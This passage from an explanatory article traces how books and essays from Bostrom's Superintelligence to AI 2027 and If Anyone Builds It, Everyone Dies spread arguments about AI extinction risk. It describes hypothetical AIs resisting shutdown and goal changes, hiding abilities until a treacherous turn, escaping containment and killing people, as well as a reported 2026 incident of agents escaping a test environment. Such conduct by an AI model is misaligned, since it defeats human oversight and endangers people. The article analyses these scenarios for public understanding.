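# How popular writing shaped public and recruit views of AI risk after 2014

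## The argument about AI risk and the writing that carried it to the public

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Its worst forms are existential risks, which threaten either extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Before 2014, only a small circle of philosophers, programmers and bloggers paid much attention to the idea. That year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned about AI in public. More books, essays and open letters followed, and in September 2026 a researcher's resignation message on the subject drew well over 100 million views on social media.

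Concern about AI risk grew over the same years, but AI itself changed even faster, so separating out the effect of the writing takes care. The earlier alarm over molecular nanotechnology offers a comparison, because it also began with a popular book but ended very differently. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced a wide readership to this proposed technology, in which tiny machines would build products with atomic precision, and to the "grey goo" scenario, in which self-copying nanomachines consume the living world.

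### The core argument

The argument starts from the observation that humans dominate other species because they have cleverer brains, even though some of those species have stronger muscles or sharper claws (publisher's summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, paperback edition, 2016). The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas themselves. If someone builds a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, the fate of people could depend on it in the same way.

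The second part of the argument is about goals, since a powerful machine that wanted what people want would be welcome. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), an early academic review of the book, explains this part through two of Bostrom's theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, because intelligence measures how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever they are. An agent as clever as Einstein could, without contradiction, want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some intermediate ones: staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. The grass-counting agent has a reason to stop anyone from switching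 it off, since it couldn't count afterwards, and to stop anyone from rewriting its goals, since the rewritten version might not care about grass.

Together the two theses explain why a mistake could be impossible to correct. Engineers fix ordinary software by stopping it and changing it. A system more capable than its makers, with a goal slightly different from the one they meant, would have a reason to prevent both and might be able to. Making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend is called the alignment problem, and plain instructions do not solve it. Brundage repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI ordered to keep humans "safe and happy" might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. None of this involves malice. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays on the subject predate Bostrom's book, wrote that the AI neither hates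 nor loves you, but can use the atoms in your body for something else.

How sudden the danger would be depends on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, a slow one years. Bostrom models the speed as a ratio:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. At first, human developers supply the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so the effort rises with the system's intelligence. Suppose the effort is proportional to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is linear. If recalcitrance rises faster than that,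 growth slows.

The early objections that Brundage collects concern different parts of this ratio. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that research might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which would mean a steep rise in recalcitrance. Bengio also noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the effort could concentrate in one place. Hanson took "intelligence" to be a name for having many good mental modules, and so saw no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who analysed the book chapter by chapter, questioned the ratio itself, having found surprisingly little evidence that funding for a technology, a rough measure of effort, strongly affects how fast it advances. Brundage thought Bostrom had left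 the matter unsettled but had done enough to defeat the "null hypothesis" that AI's future risks need no attention today.

Ten years later the same premise, a runaway "intelligence explosion", still divided the field. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review in the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier called it probably the most controversial premise among people who worry about superintelligence. If one system surpasses everyone in a short time, humanity gets a single attempt at alignment and cannot learn from failures. If AI improves more continuously, researchers can study weaker systems, catch some of them misbehaving and adjust. Yudkowsky has replied to Collier that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. That seems right for the claim that AI is dangerous enough to deserve serious work. But Collier has the stronger position on the claim that building superintelligence would almost certainly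 cause extinction, because near-certainty requires that nothing learned from earlier systems will help.

### The situation before 2014

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a superintelligence. He soon grew more worried about the risks and shifted the organisation's focus to them. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He made his case on mailing lists and on two group blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, mostly between 2005 and 2008. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* estimates that his collected essays, known as the Sequences, run to about 1.2 to 1.4 million words. His reflections on AI are scattered among essays on probability, bias and the philosophy of science.

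From 2010 Yudkowsky also published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* online, chapter by chapter, a fan fiction in which Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. AI hardly appears in it, but it was an easier introduction to the same habits of thought for people who would never have started with a million words of essays. The readers and writers who gathered around Yudkowsky's work and LessWrong became known as the rationalist community. It overlapped with effective altruism, a movement that took shape around 2011 and tries to find and do what helps others most. Effective altruism became an early source of money and people for work on AI risk.

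Universities took little interest in AI risk. Bostrom had directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford since 2005, and Cambridge gained a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, but both were small and studied several dangers. According to Brundage, the literature before *Superintelligence* consisted mostly of conference papers such as Steve Omohundro's on the "basic drives" of AI systems (2008), wide-ranging edited volumes, and journalistic books such as James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013). Brundage judged Bostrom's book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than any of them. Oxford University Press published it, so readers with no patience for blogs now had a source they could cite.

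### The main works and their readership

- July 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a *New York Times* bestseller.
- August to December 2014: Musk calls AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons; Hawking tells the BBC that it could end the human race.
- January 2015: Tim Urban's two-part essay "The AI Revolution" on the blog Wait But Why; the first part had 22,000 social media shares when the second appeared.
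- August 2017: *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark.
- October 2019: *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.
- March 2020: *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, on existential risks of all kinds.
- March 2023: an open letter calls for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems; more than 30,000 people sign.
- May 2023: a one-sentence statement puts AI among the extinction risks; hundreds of prominent AI figures sign, as Apple Books' page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recalls.
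- April 2025: *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario; almost a million visitors in the first weeks, by the count in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*.
- September 2025: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares; seventh on the *New York Times* list for print and e-book nonfiction combined, eighth for hardcover nonfiction.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon's thread on X announcing his resignation from the AI company Anthropic; 169 million views of the first post within a week.

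None of these numbers measures readership. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* calls all 30,000 signers of the 2023 pause letter "experts", though anyone could sign online. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares told supporters that preorders count towards first-week sales, which determine a book's place on the bestseller list, and that this place affects how many people read it. MIRI's notice *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) offered two online events with the authors to anyone who preordered. A high ranking therefore shows that many people bought the book in the same week, some of them already convinced and buying at the authors' request. The rankings appear in *iabied is on the nyt bestseller list*, a LessWrong discussion in which one participant wondered what they meant when the book had so few Amazon reviews.

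Totals also don't show who is reading. Pearl (2026) notes with some dismay in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* that US Vice President JD Vance has said he read *AI 2027*. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Congress in January 2026.

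Coxon's thread is the most widely seen warning so far by a large margin. Coxon, who was 27 and had spent three years on the early training of AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, reported that the first post passed 150 million views within two days. Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, reproduced a copy on 15 September that showed 169 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared this with an almost identical resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views. The next most viewed warning of 2026 was a February essay by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, mainly about jobs. It had more than 87 million views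 by late June, according to a Chinese blog that excerpted it, robertyjlai (2026), in *Something Big Is Happening*.

A view on X means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for several views. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows 24.1 million views on 10 September for a later post in Coxon's thread, in which Coxon says the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The opening post had over 150 million views that same afternoon, so the post with the extinction claim had about a sixth as many. Someone who finished *Superintelligence* read more than 300 dense pages, so it makes no sense to add views of a post to figures for the book.

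### Awareness, belief and career change

Writing about AI risk can have three separate effects on readers. It can make them aware of the argument, change their beliefs (for instance, how probable they think a catastrophe is), or turn them into recruits, people who change their study, job or funding to work on the problem. Awareness of the argument does not guarantee a change in belief, and very few people who believe the argument do anything about it professionally.

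Awareness is the easiest to detect. View counts, news coverage and polls that ask whether people have heard of an idea can all provide evidence of it. Forlini, who reports on AI, gives a small but relevant example. In a group chat of journalists on other beats, a friend asked for her thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse", which had never happened to her before Coxon's thread.

We can't tell from the friend's question whether she believed it. The psychologist Gary Marcus plainly knew the thread well and rejected its main conclusion. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he credits Coxon with casting light on what people inside the companies think, then tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. Belief also comes in degrees. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, endorsed Coxon's account and put the chance of extinction within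 a decade above 10 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares regard extinction as the default result of building superintelligence. A poll that asks whether people are "concerned about AI" would group all of these people with someone worried about their job.

Even with a good measure of belief, it is hard to tell what changed it. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argues that Coxon was repeating an old message to a newly fearful public. That summer OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for slowing development. People were also worried about jobs, data centres and electricity bills. If polls showed more fear in October than in June, any of these could be the cause, as could Coxon's thread. Readers of a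 book on AI risk also differ from non-readers before they open it. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people observed are not typical of those one wants to know about. An experiment avoids both problems by randomly assigning some people to read a text and others to read something else. It can also vary the framing, meaning which cause, image, comparison and remedy the text emphasises. However, a few minutes of paid reading may not resemble a month with a book, and any change in belief may fade within weeks.

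Career changes are too rare for national polls to detect. Suppose a million American adults read an essay and one in ten thousand of them became a recruit. That would add a hundred people, a large number for a field as small as AI safety was in 2015. A national poll of a thousand adults would include about four readers of the essay and almost certainly no recruits. The evidence has to come from job and grant records and from asking people in the field what brought them there. Collier thinks it likely that most people in AI safety chose the work because of Yudkowsky "in some way or another", but gives no data, and the phrase could cover someone who heard about the Sequences from a flatmate. Much of the field's growth also came through field-building, deliberate efforts to enlarge it through courses, fellowships, student groups and outreach. A researcher who names *Superintelligence* as the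 turning point may have read it because a student group handed out copies. A survey of the field also misses anyone who read the same book, found it absurd and went to work on something else.

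## How the books and essays presented the danger

### Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*

Little in *Superintelligence* was new to the small circle that already worried about AI. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) credited the book with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas that had developed at the margins of academia. Bostrom (2012) had already set out the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses in *The Superintelligent Will*, which began by warning against imagining AI as a kind of person. He argued that even people who seem as different as the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill have nearly identical brains, and that all human minds sit close together in the space of possible minds. An alien would at least have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its young. An AI need not care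 about any of these, and its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

A common objection is that a truly intelligent machine would see that a goal such as counting sand is pointless. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. By that definition, a machine could plan brilliantly and still lack whatever it takes to understand moral truths, even if such truths exist and anyone who fully understood them would feel moved to act on them. The orthogonality thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a machine any particular goal would be easy, though he thought a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build in than anything like human values.

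The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any agent has reasons to stay in existence, keep its goals and gather resources, but Bostrom allowed for exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of others who can inspect them, or drop part of a goal that takes up too much storage. He also disliked Omohundro's word "drives" for the tendencies the thesis describes, because it suggests an inner urge, and people do things like file tax returns for instrumental reasons without feeling a drive to do so.

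Neither thesis implies that a weak machine is dangerous, so the book also discusses how a machine could become powerful. Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes to days, a moderate one as months to years, and a slow one as decades or centuries (later writers usually call anything that takes years slow). As Brundage notes, Bostrom wrote that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded" but wanted readers to take the faster ones seriously. The speed matters because projects may be competing. A project with a six-month lead would complete a week-long takeoff before its nearest rival began one, but the same lead would mean little if takeoff lasted twenty years. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage", and a single power that has used one to take control a "singleton".

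The last step in the argument is that testing might not help. An extract from the book, posted online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes a future in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at civilians. Engineers respond with smarter systems, which make fewer mistakes. The public concludes that smarter AI is safer, and people who warned of disaster look foolish. A research team then tests a much more general system in a closed environment, finds it cooperative and lets it out. But a system with harmful goals also has a reason to cooperate while people can still stop it. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when it no longer needs to cooperate. The AI doesn't have to plan this turn long in advance. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might give useful answers and earn money for years, until it becomes clever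 enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

Bostrom argued that a dangerous AI could behave well while it was weak and turn on people later, a possibility he called the treacherous turn. Good behaviour would then be no evidence that a system was safe, which makes the argument hard to test from outside. His overall conclusion is also cautious. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, rebuilt the argument premise by premise and stated its thesis as the claim that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. In the preface, which the blog post *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016) reproduces, Bostrom warns that many of the book's points "are probably wrong" and describes its many uses of "possibly" and "might" as an "unsightly smudge". Near the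 end, however, he compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb, so a reader could come away with an impression of either caution or alarm.

### Paperclips and genies

Bostrom had already used the best-known example in *Superintelligence* in a 2003 paper. In the book's version, an AI manages a factory and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. While the AI is weak, it improves the production line, which pleases the owner. Once it is strong, it looks for more metal, energy and space. It has reason to get rid of people, because they use all three and might switch it off. It eventually turns the Earth, and then much of the observable universe, into paperclips.

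A smaller target, such as exactly one million paperclips, doesn't fix this. A careful reasoner never becomes completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it still gains something by checking after the millionth paperclip. It can build better instruments, then more computers to look for errors in its own reasoning, and nothing in its goal makes it stop. Bostrom calls this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion".

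The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted Yudkowsky's summary of the case for AI risk and went through it point by point. The summary uses a paperclip-making machine to repeat Yudkowsky's point about the atoms in your body. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of Yudkowsky's statement of the orthogonality thesis too "jargony" to know whether he agreed. The paperclip story can be told without jargon, which probably helped it spread further than the theses it illustrates.

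A second group of examples concerns wishes that come true in the wrong way. In Bostrom's examples, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins, and an AI told to make them happy implants electrodes in their pleasure centres. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that the idea is old, with genies and King Midas as the famous cases. The notes trace its use for AI back at least to *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story from 1947.

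These examples blur two different mistakes. In the first, the machine pursues exactly the goal people gave it, but the goal turns out to be bad. In the second, people try to give the machine a good goal and it ends up with a different one. Yudkowsky has complained that the paperclip story, as most people tell it, illustrates only the first mistake, whereas he was more worried about the second. More careful instructions might prevent the first mistake but would not help with the second. Some of the later books focus on the first mistake and others on the second.

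### How Tim Urban retold it

Most of Bostrom's argument reached a much wider public through a blog known for long, jokey essays with stick-figure drawings. Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015) kept the two theses, along with the fast takeoff, the treacherous turn and the singleton, but its framing drew more on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a well-known optimist about technology.

The first part of Urban's essay, which Gizmodo Australia republished, begins with a man from 1750 who visits 2015 and dies of shock. Urban uses this to define a "Die Progress Unit", the amount of progress needed to kill a time traveller. He says that hunter-gatherers took over 100,000 years to make that much progress, farming societies about 12,000, and industrial societies only a couple of centuries. Urban bases this on Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, the idea that progress speeds up because more advanced societies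 advance faster. Kurzweil expected the twenty-first century to bring 1,000 times as much progress as the twentieth. Urban also calculates that $1,000 bought about a trillionth of a human brain's computing power in 1985, a billionth in 1995, a millionth in 2005 and a thousandth in 2015. At that rate, it would buy the computing power of a whole brain in 2025.

Bostrom's argument does not depend on Urban's curves. It is about what happens once machines reach human-level intelligence, and it would be just as strong if that took 200 years. The curves gave Urban's readers a reason to care now, but they also tied his warning to a claim about history that could be wrong without affecting the danger.

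The second part of Wait But Why (2015) presents the future as a balance beam. Every species wobbles along it, and 99.9 percent have already fallen off into extinction. Superintelligence could push humanity off the same side, or off the other side into immortality. Urban took these two "attractor states" from Bostrom but gives immortality far more space than Bostrom does. Before discussing the danger, he describes Kurzweil's predictions of human-level AI by 2029, nanobots that repair the body, and an end to ageing. He also quotes Bostrom agreeing that a superintelligence could give people indefinite lifespans. At the end, Urban says he is torn, because great caution might delay a cure for death until just after he dies.

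While discussing nanobots, Urban digressed to grey goo. If all life contains about 10^45 carbon atoms and one nanobot contains 10^6, then 10^39 nanobots would use up everything alive. Starting from one nanobot, that would take about 130 doublings (2^130 is about 10^39), or roughly three and a half hours at 100 seconds each. Drexler emailed Urban after reading the post, and Urban added Drexler's comment to it: "People love scare stories, and this one belongs with the zombies."

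Urban's most memorable addition is Turry, a robot arm that a 15-person company called Robotica built to handwrite marketing notes. Its goal is to write and test as many notes as it can and keep improving. It practises one message, "We love our customers." Turry improves quickly and one day asks for access to everyday English so that its notes will sound more natural. The engineers break their own safety rule and connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later, everyone in the office starts coughing and dies, as does everyone else on Earth. Turry then covers the planet with stacks of notes and sends out probes to write more elsewhere.

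After the story, Urban explains it in Bostrom's terms. Turry had been hiding its abilities (the "covert preparation phase"), used the internet connection to copy itself and order the parts for nanobots (the "escape"), and released a poison gas everywhere at once (the "strike"). The logic is the same as in the paperclip factory, but the story has characters who make a decision that a reader can imagine making. Urban insists that nobody serious is talking about evil robots and warns at length against treating AI as human. Still, some readers may mainly remember that he gives the machine a woman's pronoun and has it "playing dumb".

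The main thing Urban dropped from Bostrom's book was its doubt. Bostrom writes in his preface that he expects to have made many mistakes, while Urban tells readers that "every single thing" he is about to say is real science. Urban quotes the passage about children and a bomb, but he leaves out Bostrom's chapters on how society should respond, including the principle that it should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. At the end, Urban asks only that people talk about the subject.

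The timelines in the essay don't fit its story very well either. The first part imagines a machine that goes from the understanding of a four-year-old to 170,000 times human intelligence in about two and a half hours. But Urban also reports a survey of AI experts by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that the step from there to superintelligence would take two years or less and a 75 percent chance that it would take 30 years or less. Urban guesses that the midpoint would be 20 years, which puts superintelligence at 2060.

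Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, liked the essay but published a long list of corrections in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015). He pointed out that belief in a very quick takeoff was a minority position, and that some learning has to wait for slow physical processes. The 2040 figure combined several surveys, including some that mostly polled people who were not AI scientists, and the most cited AI scientists gave a median of 2050. Nobody had emulated a flatworm's brain, although Urban said they had. Kurzweil had graded his own predictions to get his well-known 86 percent success rate. Most AI systems of the time, including Siri, did not pursue goals in the way Turry does.

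By Muehlhauser's account, the essay overstated how soon and how suddenly the danger would come, but understated how pessimistic the worried experts were. Urban had placed these experts on "Anxious Avenue", unsure whether the outcome would be wonderful or terrible. According to Muehlhauser, many of them were 65 to 85 percent confident that superintelligence would cause human extinction. He ended by inviting gifted mathematicians and computer scientists to apply for jobs at MIRI. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, another organisation in the field, praised the essay without reservation. In *Wait But Why*, a piece on the institute's website, Guan (2015) called it "a perfect primer for the layperson".

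### The later books and *AI 2027*

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* also opens with a story, but any villains in it are people. The Omega Team, a secret group inside a large company, builds an AI called Prometheus that is good at designing AI. Within a day it is far better than its first version. The team keeps it cut off from the internet and uses it to earn money, first through small online tasks and then through animated films. New companies, news channels and political movements follow, and after some years the team controls the world. Prometheus never rebels in this story, though a later chapter imagines how it might have escaped. Tegmark also describes a dozen possible futures, from a libertarian utopia to a world in which machines keep a few humans as zoo animals, and asks readers which they would want. He argues that the danger comes from an AI's competence and doesn't require malice, just as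 people who build a hydroelectric dam don't hate the ants in the valley it floods.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell traces the danger to how his own profession defines success. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective and reward it for reaching that objective. This works while machines are weak, because people can notice a badly chosen objective and change it. A sufficiently capable machine would resist the change. Russell explains why with a joke about a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if it's dead. His main image is King Midas, so the book clearly presents the danger as the first mistake, giving the wrong instruction.

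He proposes to stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, should start out uncertain about what they are, and should learn about them from what people do. Russell shows with an example why this would make it accept being switched off. A robot, Robbie, is considering booking a hotel for its owner, Harriet. As far as Robbie knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with all values equally likely. It has three options:

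- Book at once: the average value is +10.
- Switch itself off: the value is 0.
- Propose the booking and let Harriet decide: there is a 40 percent chance that she dislikes it and switches Robbie off, for a value of 0, and a 60 percent chance that she agrees, for an average of +30. The expected value is 0.6 × 30 = +18.

Robbie, the robot, does best by asking Harriet, the human, before it acts. In general, if U is the unknown value of an action to the human, letting the human decide is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the better of acting at once and shutting down. This advantage comes from Robbie's uncertainty, so Robbie gains nothing by asking once it is sure what Harriet wants. If Harriet often chooses badly, asking may do worse than acting. Russell discusses both problems. His remedy is still the most developed technical one in these works, and it gives a reader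 trained in computer science something to work on.

In *The Precipice*, Ord treats AI as one of several existential risks and estimates the chance that each will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He puts it at about 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together. His total is 1 in 6, the odds of Russian roulette. Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, and he calls the case for AI risk the most speculative of the major ones in the book. Unlike the stories, the numbers let readers compare AI with dangers they already know, but they are also easy to repeat without his warning.

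*AI 2027*, written by five people led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, came out after millions of people had used chatbots, so it could build its story on a familiar technology instead of a handwriting robot. It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each generation of AI to speed up work on the next. By March 2027 the company has AI that programs better than any person. China steals one of the models, and the race makes every delay look dangerous. In the autumn, researchers find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, has been deceiving them and is designing its successor to serve its own aims. A committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has two endings. In one, the company races on, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and makes its AI safe, and a handful of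 people end up with enormous power.

In AI 2027, Agent-4's aims are a by-product of training rather than the result of a stupid instruction, so this is the second mistake, and competition keeps people from correcting it. AI 2027 presented its scenario as a forecast with wide margins. When it was published, the authors thought the year in the title was about the most likely one, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They didn't recommend either ending, and they offered prizes to people who wrote alternative scenarios.

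In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the second mistake central to their argument. Engineers don't write a modern AI line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what goals it has acquired. The book compares this to evolution, which "trained" human ancestors to seek out energy-rich food. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. In the same way, a system trained to be helpful could end up with a goal that only resembled helpfulness during training, and with enough power it would pursue that goal instead. The middle of the book tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from its company, hides, gathers resources and eventually kills everyone.

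Bostrom called catastrophe a plausible default outcome, but Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. They argue that an outcome can be predictable even when the path to it is not, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. The analogy explains how such a prediction could be possible, but it may not apply to superintelligence, which nobody has observed, whereas physicists have often observed ice melting. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that stops the development of superintelligence, with monitoring of any cluster of more than eight of the best chips of 2024, and they ask readers to press their governments for it.

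| Work | Cause of harm | Speed | Certainty | Central image | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | A powerful system whose goal leaves out human welfare | Probably minutes to years after human level | A plausible default | The paperclip factory | Work on control before the machines arrive |
| *The AI Revolution* (2015) | A careless, very simple goal | Hours or days after human level | Extinction or immortality, with the odds open | Turry; the balance beam | Talk about it |
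| *Life 3.0* (2017) | Capable machines with other goals, or the people who control them | Left open; a day in the opening story | Many futures, none favoured | The Omega Team's secret project | Decide which future to aim for |
| *Human Compatible* (2019) | A fixed objective that is wrong | Left open | Serious, but avoidable | King Midas | Build machines that are unsure what people want |
| *The Precipice* (2020) | Unaligned AI that takes control | Left open; within a century | About 1 in 10 | Russian roulette | Treat existential risk as a global priority |
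| *AI 2027* (2025) | Goals that emerge in training, and a race that prevents correction | Months | One scenario with two endings | The vote on Agent-4 | Argue with the forecast and write a better one |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Goals that emerge in training | Left open, but with only one attempt | Close to certain if built with present methods | Sable; ice in hot water | Demand an international halt |

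Over eleven years, these works present AI less as a servant that takes instructions too literally and more as an unfamiliar mind. The writers' requests also shift from research to political action. Their certainty follows no such steady trend. Russell and Ord, writing in the middle of the period, are calmer than Urban before them and much calmer than Yudkowsky and Soares after them.

### Reviewers' objections and the authors' answers

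Authors in this field have put a lot of effort into answering a charge they consider a misreading. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020) retells an anecdote from Russell's book. At a World Economic Forum meeting, Russell guessed off the record that superintelligence might arrive within his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* published an article about it with pictures of rampaging Terminators. In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, Muehlhauser (2015) listed his answers to critics since *Superintelligence* and labelled each by what he thought the critic had got wrong. "Malevolence confusion", the belief that the worry is about machines turning evil, came up repeatedly. Confusion about timelines came up in all four of his own replies.

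Looking back after ten years, Quillette (2024) granted that doom seems highly likely if one accepts Bostrom's premises, but called those premises anthropomorphic. It suggested that a curious superintelligence might keep a populated Earth as an "organism lab" and mine the asteroids instead. Bostrom's work already contains an answer, that curiosity about living things is itself a trait of evolved minds and nobody should assume an AI would have it. His picture of an agent that pursues one fixed goal through every change in itself is harder to defend. This may not be a human trait, but it is a strong assumption about how machines work, and how well it describes later systems is an empirical question.

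Other reviewers accepted the logic but objected to the emphasis. Dihal, who studied stories about AI at Cambridge, found *Human Compatible* clear, calm and often funny, but wished that such a good writer had chosen another subject. Dihal thought too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about unfair algorithms, privacy and computing's energy use. Russell ends his chapter on the debate by quoting the blogger Scott Alexander, who suggests getting "a couple of bright people" to start on the problem. Dihal agreed, but emphasized that it should be only "a couple".

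Russell had already answered the related argument that the danger is too distant to worry about. In an analogy that Muehlhauser traces to him, a superior alien civilisation sends a message that it will arrive in a few decades, and humanity replies that it will leave the lights on. The analogy is effective against complacency, but it doesn't help anyone decide how to divide money and attention between an uncertain future danger and harms that people suffer today.

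Dihal also wrote that superintelligence within a generation is a much smaller risk than a climate disaster or world war that leaves survivors rubbing sticks together for fire. Ord's figures, published a month later, make AI the larger risk by a factor of a hundred, but they cover only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers. A war that killed billions and set civilisation back by centuries would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now could therefore accept all of Ord's numbers and still share Dihal's priorities.

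The reviewer of *Life 3.0* in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, was harsher, writing that the book was "hardly about AI at all" apart from one chapter and suggesting that Tegmark might have a career in science fiction films. The reviewer thought it close to irresponsible to call AI a more imminent existential threat than climate change, because forecasts about AI are speculation, unlike climate scientists' precise projections. The reviewer preferred the approach of a Google-led paper that discussed accidents in terms of practical problems with existing methods. Some of this is unfair. The review describes the opening story as a computer taking over the world, when a group of people does so with a computer's help. It also says Tegmark suggests that superintelligence is just around the corner, but he calls it a myth that anyone knows the date, and treats decades,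 centuries and never as live possibilities. Still, a reader who mainly remembers the story, which Tegmark chose to put first, could easily make both mistakes.

In a 2016 talk, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski criticized the whole style of thinking behind Bostrom's argument. He set out its premises fairly, then told his audience to be especially wary of an idea that makes its believers feel so important and leads to such extreme conclusions. He also feared that it would distract people from the ways companies were already misusing AI. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) treated whether the core idea is right and how the discussion looks from outside as separate questions. This was reasonable, since an argument can attract odd people and still be sound, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Most readers of a popular book can't check the argument themselves, so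 the manner of the people making it is part of the evidence they have.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* drew objections to its tone even from allies. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and was broadly sympathetic to the book, thought the Sable story sounded like needlessly dramatic science fiction because it depends on a sudden technical leap. Collier's doubts about a runaway intelligence explosion apply to the same chapters. Yudkowsky and Soares say in the book that Sable is only one illustration and that real events would go differently. They put many of their answers to objections on a website that each chapter links to. They regard the book's bluntness as honesty, since they believe what the title says. Soares had also defended bluntness as a tactic in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), where he argued that people who mention the danger with embarrassment teach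 their listeners to find it embarrassing, and that he got a better hearing, including from politicians, when he stated it plainly.

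## Which claims held up against later AI systems, and which misled

The popularity of a framing and its accuracy need separate checks, because writers can keep repeating an idea that real systems have contradicted and can drop one that later turns out to be right. In *Quote of the Day* (February 2026), the blogger Joe Huffman argued that people already use AI to make smarter AI. He supported this with Urban's 2015 passage about a machine that becomes superintelligent within hours, although nothing of the kind had happened in the eleven years since.

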